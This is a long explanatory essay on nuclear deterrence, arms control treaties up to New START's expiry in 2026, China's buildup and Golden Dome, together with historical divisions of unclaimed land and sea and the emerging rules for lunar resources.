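Meanwhile, the end of the European empires created dozens of new states that belonged to neither sphere. Unlike an unclaimed asteroid, they had their own people and governments, but their allegiance was open. Portugal left Angola in November 1975, three months after the Helsinki conference. Cuba sent tens of thousands of troops, with Soviet weapons, to support one side in Angola's civil war, while the United States and South Africa backed its opponents. The historian Paul Thomas Chamberlin estimates that more than 20 million people died in the wars of the Cold War era, most of them in Asia.

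Gains outside Europe were also easier to lose. Egypt expelled its Soviet advisers in 1972 and later became an American ally. In 1977 Somalia, which the Soviet Union had armed, invaded Ethiopia. The Soviet Union switched its support to Ethiopia, and Somalia turned to the United States. In Europe, by contrast, each superpower had large armies stationed there, and the other knew it would use them.

### Why neither side could attack

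A first strike is an attempt to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A second-strike force is the weapons that would survive such an attack and could be used to retaliate. If both sides have a second-strike force large enough to ruin the other, neither can gain by attacking. This is called mutual deterrence, and it works even though neither side can protect its own cities.

The security of a second-strike force depends on the details of the weapons. Suppose Arden and Brule each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and four out of five warheads destroy the silo they are aimed at. If Arden fires all its missiles, one at each of Brule's silos, it destroys 800 of Brule's missiles. Arden then has no missiles left, while Brule still has 200.

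Now suppose engineers fit ten warheads to every missile and can aim each warhead separately. Arden can send two warheads at each of Brule's silos with only 200 missiles. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, chance of surviving both, so Brule keeps 40 missiles while Arden keeps 800. Striking first now gives Arden a 20-to-1 lead in missiles, but it is still far too dangerous, because Brule's 40 missiles carry 400 warheads, enough to destroy every large city in Arden. If Brule also has missiles on submarines, a first strike is even more dangerous, because Arden cannot find the submarines to target them. The United States sent its first submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol in 1960.

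Missile defences can upset this balance. Suppose Arden builds interceptors that stop 99 per cent of incoming warheads. If Brule launched all 10,000 of its warheads, 100 would get through. If Arden struck first and left Brule with 400, only four would get through. Such a shield would therefore be nearly useless against a full attack but could be very useful to a country that attacked first, and Brule cannot know which use Arden intends.

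The retaliation needed was surprisingly small. In the 1960s American defence officials calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. Using 800 warheads would raise the deaths to 39 per cent, but the damage to industry only to 77 per cent.

### What the agreements limited

The superpowers negotiated over these weapons for decades. Each agreement left something out.

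| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | End of its limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences: two sites for each side, later one, with 100 interceptors at each, and none based in space | Offensive weapons | 2002 |
| SALT interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines | Warheads per missile, and bombers | 1977 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Missiles on ships and aircraft | 2019 |
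| START (1991) | 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Short-range weapons and stored warheads | 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Short-range weapons and stored warheads | 2026 |

The limits for the 1991 treaty are those in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

The ABM Treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate by limiting missile defences. The SALT agreement was less effective, because it froze the number of launchers just as both sides were learning to put several warheads on each missile. Both sides then competed by adding warheads, much as the Washington Treaty's signatories had turned from battleships to cruisers.

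The INF Treaty abolished a class of weapons and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. The Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then the political rivalry was easing, and the deepest cuts in total stockpiles came after it ended. A government could also make large cuts without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts eight days later.

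### Did secure arsenals make the race pointless?

Robert Jervis, who had earlier described the security dilemma, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that secure second-strike forces had changed international politics. A state no longer had to defeat its enemy's army to protect itself, and no weapons it built could make victory possible. It could therefore make itself safe without making its rival less safe. If so, major powers would avoid war, crises would become rarer, and the exact balance of weapons would matter little.

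If so, both sides should have stopped building once their forces were secure. Jervis thought they continued largely because their leaders mistakenly kept treating nuclear weapons like ordinary ones, where having more is always better. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices, according to a study edited by Stephen Schwartz.

Brendan Rittenhouse Green rejects this explanation in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). He argues that leaders could not be sure their forces would stay secure, and that American officials in the 1970s saw a chance to get ahead in accuracy and detection. Limits on the number of weapons suited them because the United States was better at improving its weapons than at outbuilding the Soviet Union. Green and Austin Long have also shown that the American navy became good at tracking Soviet missile submarines.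 The Soviet Union responded by keeping many of its submarines close to home, where its own forces could guard them.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue more broadly in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a stalemate lasts only as long as the technology that created it, so it is sensible to try to escape one and to worry that a rival will. In earlier work they estimated that a warhead from an American submarine-launched missile had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that better accuracy had since raised this to about 80 per cent. Two warheads would destroy a silo 96 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent in 1985. Better sensors might similarly make mobile missiles and submarines easier to find.

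The two camps agree that a full nuclear attack would have been extremely dangerous, but disagree about whether an advantage is worth having if it falls short of the ability to disarm the rival completely. Jervis thought no sane leader would start a war in which their country might lose even a few cities. His critics answer that a rival that fears losing its deterrent may give way in a crisis, or spend heavily to avoid having to give way.

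The record of crises doesn't settle whether nuclear weapons help a country get its way. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons tended to get its way in crises between nuclear powers. The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with nuclear weapons were no better than others at making threats succeed. There have been few such crises, and the results depend on how a researcher decides who won each one.

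The peace in Europe supports Jervis, but governments kept arming, which supports his critics. Both could be right, since a force may be secure enough to prevent an attack but not secure enough for its owner to stop building. In Fearon's model of arming, each side needs more arms to be safe when attacking gets easier. New technology that makes attacking easier could therefore restart a race that had stopped, even if neither side's aims had changed.

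### How the rivalry ended

By the early 1980s the Soviet economy was growing slowly, and most Western estimates put military spending at 15 per cent of output or more, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. The price of oil, a major Soviet export, roughly halved in 1986. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that these pressures, together with Soviet isolation from Western technology, made retreat look increasingly necessary to a wide range of Soviet officials.

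Economic strain alone is a poor explanation for why the Cold War ended when it did, since the Soviet slowdown had begun in the 1970s and Gorbachev's predecessors had kept arming. North Korea has endured much worse economic hardship and still builds nuclear weapons. Archie Brown, a British historian of Soviet politics, therefore stresses Gorbachev's own choices. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut the armed forces by 500,000 people without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall instead of sending troops to save them, as earlier Soviet leaders had done in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

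Soviet leaders worried about President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and some of Reagan's admirers credit it with forcing the Soviet Union to give in. But in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the shield as a condition for the INF Treaty, which suggests he had come to see it as a smaller threat.

The Soviet Union collapsed after the rivalry had ended, so its collapse cannot explain that ending. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989 and Germany reunified within a year, while the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991. The collapse does explain why the rivalry did not soon resume, since Russia inherited about half of the Soviet population and a shrinking economy.

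The most convincing account combines the first two causes. The economy gave any Soviet leader reasons to retreat, and Gorbachev was willing to act on them. Deterrence may also have helped. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry argued in 1991 that nuclear weapons had made the Soviet Union safe enough from invasion to give up its ring of allies. If they were right, nuclear weapons made it less dangerous to end the rivalry, even though they had also kept the arms race going.

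### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. Russia said it would keep to these limits as long as the United States did.

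President Donald Trump turned down the Russian offer, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). The two sides reportedly had an informal understanding that neither would do anything drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When those six months ended in August, the two governments were not holding talks of any kind, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

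The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

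Either side could add weapons fairly quickly by putting stored warheads on missiles it already has. The United States keeps about 1,930 warheads in reserve, more than the 1,700 or so it has deployed. New missiles will take much longer. Kristensen and Korda report that America's next land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget, and that Russia's new heavy missile is more than eight years late. With the treaty gone, the public no longer has the official declarations that would have shown whether either side was expanding its arsenal.

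The world's total stock of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia.

### China's build-up

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and now has about 620. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the current total at about 600, with more in production. China has also built some 320 missile silos in three desert areas since 2020. The American defence department expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require faster growth than SIPRI has recorded. China added about 47 warheads a year on average between 2019 and the start of 2026, but only about 20 in 2025, and it would need to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030. Even then it would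 have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has now.

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, attributes the buildup to China's fear that it might be unable to retaliate after an American first strike. In the 1980s China's leaders judged their small force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building. After 2011 they came to see the United States as their main adversary. Few of their missiles could reach it, and they feared that an American first strike could destroy most of those and that missile defences could then stop the rest. Some American officials believe instead that China wants parity with the United States or plans to use its weapons to coerce its neighbours.

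If Zhang is right, China's conduct fits each side of the debate at a different time. In the 1980s its leaders stopped their buildup when they had enough weapons, as Jervis thought everyone should. They resumed it when a more capable rival threatened their ability to retaliate, as Lieber and Press would expect. The evidence is limited because leaders seeking superiority would also have reason to describe their plans as defensive. But China's pause in the 1980s is hard to explain if its leaders had always wanted as many weapons as possible.

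The build-up could create new dangers. According to the American defence department, China has started to develop the ability to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This protects missiles in silos but leaves leaders only minutes to find out whether an alarm is false.

### Interceptors in orbit

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and since January 2025 Trump has pursued a much larger shield called Golden Dome. His original order called for defence against all missile attacks, including those from equal powers. In September 2026 the general in charge described narrower priorities. The first stage, due by 2028, would defend against attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).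 A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology.

The most disputed part is a fleet of space-based interceptors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as satellites designed to ram a missile while its engines are still burning. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

A satellite in a low orbit circles Earth about every 90 minutes, but a long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so nearly all the interceptors will be in the wrong place when someone fires a missile. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* explains that in a design by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, 7,800 interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once, or one missile for every 780 interceptors.

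The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a full system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while the Pentagon estimates that its own plan would cost $185 billion over ten years. Interceptors in space account for about 70 per cent of the cost of buying the full system, or roughly $700 billion. If costs rose in proportion and a rival prepared ten more missiles to launch together, the United States would have to spend another $700 billion to stop them. Defense One (2026) reports that the 20-year total would fall to $448 billion without the space layer. It also quotes the general as saying that he will not put the interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

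*Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) rejects the whole plan. *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system* (Chomsky) reports CBO's conclusion that even its $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. But rivals have to plan years ahead, so they may respond to what the shield could become. They may also worry that even a weak shield might stop the few missiles they would have left after a first strike.

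### An equilibrium or a pause?

Between 1963 and 1989 the settlement dividing Europe was stable against outside attack. Neither superpower tried to take land from the other's sphere, and the settlement survived the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, martial law in Poland in 1981, and several changes of leader on both sides.

The division broke down from inside the eastern sphere, where governments depended on Soviet troops. Once Gorbachev made it clear that he would not use them, six communist governments lost power within a few months. The division was therefore an equilibrium between the superpowers only while the Soviet Union was willing to hold its half by force. A power that held distant colonies against their will could likewise lose them without losing a war to its rival.

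The division that replaced it was less clear. NATO, the American-led alliance, expanded eastward, and in 2008 it declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members but set no date and did not promise to protect them. Russia fought Georgia that year, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It has not sent an army into any NATO member. People disagree about how much NATO's expansion contributed to these wars, but the fighting has been in places whose status the two sides had not agreed on.

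The American and Russian stockpiles are about 87 per cent smaller than in 1986, and nobody has yet shown that either side has exceeded New START's limits since they expired. But the political rivalry has returned, the treaties have lapsed, and all nine nuclear powers are modernising their forces. This looks more like a long pause in the arms race than an end to it. How long the pause lasts may depend on technology as much as on politics. Zhang expects the size of China's future arsenal to depend heavily on which missile defences and first-strike weapons the United States builds.

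## How rivals have divided unclaimed land, sea and space

The status of whole continents and oceans was once as unsettled as Ukraine's is now. The contests over them resemble a race for space more closely than any arms race does, because the rivals recognised no existing owner. But people already lived in the Americas and Africa, and they suffered most of the harm when outsiders divided their land.

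| What rivals divided | How long the grab lasted | Rule that ended it | How long the rule held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lands new to Spain and Portugal | 15 months (1493–94) | A line down the Atlantic | Until 1750 between the two signatories, with many breaches; other powers never accepted it |
| Africa | About 30 years (1881–1912) | Effective occupation, then treaties between pairs of powers | Until 1914 between the powers; most of the borders still stand |
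| Antarctica | 35 years (1908–43), with disputes until 1959 | A freeze on all claims | 67 years so far |
| Coastal seas | 37 years (1945–82) | Zones measured from the shore | 44 years so far |

### A line down the Atlantic

When Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493, the king of Portugal claimed the new lands under an earlier treaty. Spain turned to Pope Alexander VI, who came from Valencia and drew a line in Spain's favour. Portugal had a strong Atlantic fleet and held out for more. In June 1494 the two countries agreed at Tordesillas to put the line 370 leagues (roughly 2,000 kilometres) west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could take any land west of the line, and Portugal any land east of it.

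Spain and Portugal probably agreed so quickly on a line through the Atlantic because neither knew what it was giving up. Nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea, and the line did not show where the two halves met on the other side of the world. After a Spanish expedition reached the Moluccas, the source of Europe's cloves, in 1521, both countries claimed them. In 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to drop its claim. Spain later colonised the Philippines, on Portugal's side, and Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far to the west of the original line. In 1750 the two governments agreed to replace the line with borders based largely on who held the land.

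Other powers did not accept the line, which Spain and Portugal had drawn before most of their eventual competitors could reach the territory it divided. England sent John Cabot to North America only three years after the treaty. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch captured much of Portugal's trade in Asia.

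Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the population of the Americas fell by about 90 per cent in the century after Columbus arrived, mostly because of diseases Europeans brought.

### Occupation as proof of ownership

In 1870 Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa. The rush for the rest began when France took Tunisia in 1881 and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent.

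Fourteen governments, none of them African, met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 and agreed that a power claiming a new stretch of coast had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. Contrary to a common belief, they did not draw most of Africa's borders. The rule, known as effective occupation, legally covered only the coasts, but governments came to apply much the same test inland. It made claims clearer but sped up the race, because an old treaty or a flag was no longer enough and each power hurried to send soldiers and officials to places it had previously ignored.

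Arriving first did not always secure a claim. In July 1898 a French captain, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, raised his flag at Fashoda on the upper Nile after a two-year journey from the Atlantic with more than 100 African soldiers. In September the British general Herbert Kitchener arrived with gunboats and about 1,500 men. France had the weaker navy and was more worried about Germany, so it ordered Marchand to leave that November. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, calls the rule that the strongest claimant becomes the owner "mightiest possession". He regards first possession as a civilised version of this rule, since somebody still has to use force against latecomers.

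In 1899 Britain and France drew a boundary between their territories on the upper Nile. In the Entente of 1904 France agreed to stop obstructing Britain in Egypt, and Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco. Germany, which had no part in the deal, challenged France over Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911. The European powers did not fight each other over African land until the First World War. After the war, the winners took Germany's colonies.

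Africa's colonial borders outlasted the empires that drew them. In 1964 the newly independent African states agreed to keep them, because reopening one could have led to disputes over all of them. Eritrea and South Sudan are the main new countries since then. But there was terrible violence inside these borders. Between 1904 and 1908 German forces in what is now Namibia killed most of the Herero people and about half of the Nama, many of them by driving them into the desert or working them to death in camps. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou found in 2016 that ethnic groups whose homelands the borders had split experienced more political violence than other groups, and that the violence was deadlier and lasted longer. A division can therefore be stable between states while causing fighting inside them.

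### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

Antarctica had no native population when seven countries claimed parts of it between 1908 and 1943. The claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped, and in 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of British surveyors who were trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

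In December 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which left ownership of the continent unsettled. The seven countries with claims there keep them, but no other country has to recognise them. No country can make a new claim, and nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken an old one. Building a base therefore gives a country no title to the ice beneath it, whereas the Berlin rule had rewarded occupation. The treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests, and lets the main members inspect each other's stations at any time. Britain and Argentina continued to observe it even when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

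Some competition continues in Antarctica, because a country that joins the Antarctic Treaty after the original signatories gets a vote only if it does substantial research there. That gives governments a reason to build stations they might not otherwise want.

The signatories gave up little by accepting the freeze, since nobody in 1959 knew how to make money from Antarctic minerals. When mining began to look more plausible, governments spent six years negotiating rules for it. They adopted the rules in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead. The ban has no end date, but from 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it. The treaty has lasted longer than most arms agreements, but no valuable discovery has yet tested it.

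### Dividing the sea

For about three centuries, most governments treated the sea beyond a narrow coastal strip as open to everyone. In September 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the oil and minerals of the American continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. In 1947 Chile and Peru also claimed the sea itself, out to 200 nautical miles. Iceland extended its fishing limit in steps from 4 nautical miles to 200. Its patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers and collided with the warships protecting them. Iceland had no navy, but it could threaten to close a base that NATO needed, and Britain gave way in 1976.

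The Law of the Sea Convention, negotiated between 1973 and 1982, gives a coastal state sovereignty over the first 12 nautical miles of sea. The state also has sole rights to the fish, oil and minerals out to 200 nautical miles, and to minerals beyond that where its continental shelf extends farther. More than a third of the ocean came under some form of national control.

Distance from the shore is easy to measure, and nearly every coastal state gained something. A state also owns the rights to its zone whether or not it uses them, so it need not rush boats or drilling rigs to the edge. But measuring from the shore makes remote islands valuable. An inhabited island far from any other land brings rights over about 430,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Germany, while a rock that cannot support people brings only about 1,600. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that none of the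 disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea qualifies for the larger zone. China has ignored the ruling, which also rejected its claim to historic rights in the area.

The seabed beyond national limits is more contentious. The convention calls it the common heritage of mankind and lets the International Seabed Authority license mining and share the proceeds. The United States refused to sign in 1982, mainly because of these provisions, and it still has not joined, although other governments weakened them in 1994.

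For decades this hardly mattered, because nobody could mine the deep seabed at a profit. Companies now want the nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese in the potato-sized nodules on the Pacific floor. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits, and within days a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine between Hawaii and Mexico under a 1980 American law. The International Seabed Authority and China objected that no country can license such mining alone. The American government says a treaty it never joined cannot bind it. The Authority's members ended their July 2025 session without agreeing on rules for commercial mining, and about 40 governments want a pause or a ban.

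Coastal states have a reason to uphold the 200-mile rule because they could lose their own zones if it collapsed. Countries with mining technology have less reason to uphold the rule for the deep seabed, under which they are supposed to share minerals they could otherwise take for themselves.

### What it costs to be first

When the law rewards whoever arrives first, people spend money to arrive early. Economists call this rule first possession, and Haddock uses a farm to illustrate its cost.

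A farmer earns 200 a year in the East. An empty plot in the West will yield 200 in a certain year, which can be called year 0. It yields 10 more in each year after that and 10 less in each year before. Ideally, nobody would farm it until year 0. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the extra income from then on is worth

10/1.1 + 20/1.1² + 30/1.1³ + … = 1,100

But anyone who waits until year 0 will find the plot taken. A farmer who moves a year early loses only 10 and gains the whole 1,100, so someone else will move two years early, and so on. Moving ten years early means losing 100 in the first year, 90 in the second and 10 in the last. With interest, these losses come to

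100 × 1.1¹⁰ + 90 × 1.1⁹ + … + 10 × 1.1 = 1,100

If the farmers are equally capable, competition moves the date earlier until the race has used up the plot's entire value. Nobody has fought and the land is undamaged, but the winner is no better off than if the plot had never existed.

The race wastes less when one competitor has a clear advantage. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, argues that this is why the law tends to award ownership at the point when claimants differ most. If everyone else would lose money by moving more than four years early, a farmer with lower costs can move just ahead of them and keep more than four-fifths of the 1,100. An even race between Arden and Brule might therefore waste far more than an uneven one, though the leader in an uneven race would take everything.

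Creating property rights can waste as much as having none. Anderson and Hill (1981), in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, argue that the amount of waste depends on who writes the rules. On the American frontier, settlers who arrived before the government formed claims clubs, which registered each member's land and required little unnecessary work. The settlers had an incentive to limit waste because they would own what was left. Congress had no such incentive, and its Homestead Act of 1862 gave 160-acre plots to people who lived on them for five years. Later versions led settlers to plant trees and dig irrigation channels that were not worth their cost.

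Britain made a similar mistake with North Sea oil in the 1960s. It favoured companies that promised to drill the most, rather than auctioning licences, and they committed to at least £80 million of exploration. Some of that would have happened anyway. But the contest encouraged companies to drill unnecessary wells with money that an auction would have raised for the government.

As the contest function predicts, people race harder for a richer prize. At noon on 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people set off to claim plots in Oklahoma, on land that the United States had obtained from the Creek and Seminole nations. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, studied more than 73,000 claims from five such rushes and a lottery. They found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper, so racing used up much of the extra value. A lottery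 avoids that loss because a faster horse does not improve anyone's chances.

Yet a government may want a rush even if the settlers waste most of what they gain. Allen (2019), in *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire*, argues that the United States had only a weak hold on the West in 1862. Giving land to railways and settlers settled the region quickly, which made American ownership real and let the government sell other land later. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, extend the argument to the early twentieth century, when the government used settlers to secure land it had taken from Native nations. A power in space might likewise build unprofitable colonies to make its claims harder to challenge.

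### Claims without a state

Gold miners in California divided land among themselves with almost no government. A sawmill worker found gold in January 1848, days before Mexico ceded the territory to the United States. The American commander then abolished Mexican mining law without replacing it. He could not have enforced a new law, because his soldiers earned $7 a month and were deserting to look for gold.

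By the end of 1848, between 5,000 and 10,000 people were mining in California. Nearly all of them carried guns, yet witnesses reported little violence. Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, argues that land was so plentiful that miners lost less by moving on than by fighting. The known goldfields had grown to more than 10,000 square miles, at least one square mile for each miner. Umbeck found no agreement from 1848 that gave an individual the sole right to a particular plot.

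In 1849 tens of thousands more people arrived and good ground became scarce. Miners began to hold meetings and set the size of claims by majority vote. Near Nevada City a claim was 30 feet square, and at Jackass Gulch it could be up to 100 feet square. A miner who left a claim idle for more than a few days usually lost it, but the others would help protect a claim that its holder was working. Umbeck thinks majority rule suited the miners because they were about equally good at shooting, so the larger group would have won a fight anyway. On one crowded riverbank, newcomers outnumbered the holders and voted to cut the holders' claims to 40 feet.

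Later researchers doubt that these claims were secure. In *Gold Rush Legacy*, Clay and Wright (2012) examined 52 sets of mining rules from 1850 to 1852. All limited the size of a claim and 42 required miners to work it, but only 24 explained how to settle disputes. The most common way to get a claim was to take over one that its holder seemed to have abandoned. In *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, McDowell (2012) describes the earliest claims as little more than a right to use a spot while digging there. The rules therefore kept the race for the richest deposits mostly peaceful but did not end it.

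The peace also excluded many people. California taxed foreign miners $20 a month in 1850, and the state repaid settlers the cost of fighting Native Californians. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that disease, hunger and killing reduced the Native population from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870.

### Settled borders and old rivalries

In *Clearing the Hurdle*, Owsiak and Rider (2013) studied whether settling borders helped to end rivalries between states from 1816 to 2001. They treated a signed border agreement as a sign that two states had overcome their commitment problem, meaning that each now trusted the other not to demand more land later. Rivalries ended sooner after such agreements, and those that continued had fewer, shorter and less severe clashes.

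This fits the Cold War in Europe, where the superpowers settled the continent's division long before their rivalry ended. But states that are already becoming friendlier may be more willing to sign a border agreement, so the agreement may not fully explain why their relations improve.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Borders and Rivalry Termination* (Rider and Owsiak, 2021), a later study of neighbouring states, found that borders were much harder to settle when they ran through land that gives its holder extra power, such as a mountain pass or an oilfield. Negotiation and mediation generally helped rivals to settle other borders, but not these. Courts and arbitrators could help even with these, though less than elsewhere. A rivalry was also less likely to end if such land was at stake. Whether the neighbours were democracies, allies or equally strong made little difference.

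China has settled its land borders with 12 of its 14 neighbours, but not with India. Talks between the two countries failed in 1959, they fought a war in 1962, and soldiers died in another border clash in 2020.

Suppose Arden and Brule both want a star system that has the only large fuel supply within ten light years. Whichever side gets it can build a bigger fleet and then demand the next system, so neither can safely give it up. Much of what rivals would want in space, including the material for solar collectors, would also help whoever held it to take more.

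### What space law leaves open

More than 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids them to claim any part of space by declaring sovereignty, occupying it or using it. As in Antarctica, building a base does not give a state ownership of the ground. Everyone may explore and use space and visit any part of the Moon, and each government is responsible for what its companies do in space. A state can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

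The treaty does not mention mining. Governments that favour mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Others object that lunar ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself, so a company that removed all the ice from a crater would have used up the place itself. The distinction between owning land and owning material becomes meaningless on the scale that Armstrong and Sandberg imagine, because a state that could not own Mercury but could own whatever it dug up there could take the planet apart and own all of it.

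The Moon Agreement of 1979 made lunar resources the common heritage of mankind, like the deep seabed. Fewer than 20 states belong to it, and none of them has landed people on the Moon. The United States in 2015, Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021 instead passed their own laws allowing companies to own the resources they extract. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil, in one case for $1, partly to establish that companies can sell it.

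In the same year the United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. More than 60 countries have now signed. The Accords endorse mining and introduce safety zones, areas around a base or a mine where others should give notice and coordinate before operating. The zones are supposed to be temporary, reasonable in size and open to visitors.

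There are good technical reasons for the safety zones in the Artemis Accords. In 1969 the Apollo 12 lander touched down less than 200 metres from an old American probe, and its exhaust blew dust at the probe fast enough to scour its surface. But a safety zone could also work like a Californian mining claim, which belonged to whoever was using it and kept others out as long as the work continued. The Accords, which China and Russia have not signed, set no maximum size or duration for the zones.

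### The lunar south pole

At the Moon's south pole, the Sun stays close to the horizon all year, so some ridges are in sunlight most of the time, while the floors of nearby craters have been dark for billions of years and contain ice. A base there could get solar power from the ridges and use the ice for drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into one of the dark craters and estimated that water made up about 6 per cent of the material it hit, give or take 3 percentage points. Nobody yet knows how much of the ice people could mine, or at what cost.

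Two coalitions want to build on the Moon. An American executive order of December 2025 set a goal of returning astronauts there by 2028 and putting the first parts of an outpost in place by 2030. China plans to land its own astronauts by 2030. It is also leading Russia and about a dozen other countries in a project to build an International Lunar Research Station, and aims to complete a basic version by 2035. Thailand and Senegal have joined both coalitions, but since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval.

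The Moon's surface is about as large as Africa and Australia combined, but the two programmes have considered some of the same sites, including the area around Shackleton crater. A safety zone with a two-kilometre radius would cover more than 12 square kilometres, enough to enclose an entire sunlit ridge. The astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a state could occupy such a ridge without claiming it. It could lay a 100-metre wire along the top as a radio telescope for studying the Sun, then ask others to stay away because any disturbance would ruin the observations.

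American officials already worry about this. In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to prepare a nuclear reactor for launch to the Moon by 2030. He warned that if China and Russia installed one first, they could declare a zone that would keep Americans out. China and Russia plan to have theirs working by the mid-2030s. So both sides, like Haddock's farmers, are hurrying to occupy a place before anyone has shown that it is worth the expense.

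### Draft rules at the United Nations

The United Nations is trying to agree on rules for space mining before anyone starts. Its committee on outer space set up a five-year working group on space resources in 2022, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024), which described a "grand bargain" between private companies and public interests as still within reach.

In October 2025, the group's officers released a revised text, the *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, through UNOOSA, the UN's space office. It separates ideas that members broadly share from wording that only some have proposed. The central question, whether extracting resources amounts to claiming territory, is still open. One proposed sentence would establish that extraction does not in itself do so, but Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on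 Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) notes that members had reached no common understanding on it. States also disagree about safety zones, whether to limit extraction, and whether miners should share their profits with other countries.

In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, said that members would go through the draft one principle at a time. The United Nations' *Outer Space*, an automatic transcript of the session, records plans for a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings, the first on 24 September. The group hopes to reach consensus by 2027, a year before the American target date for a landing.

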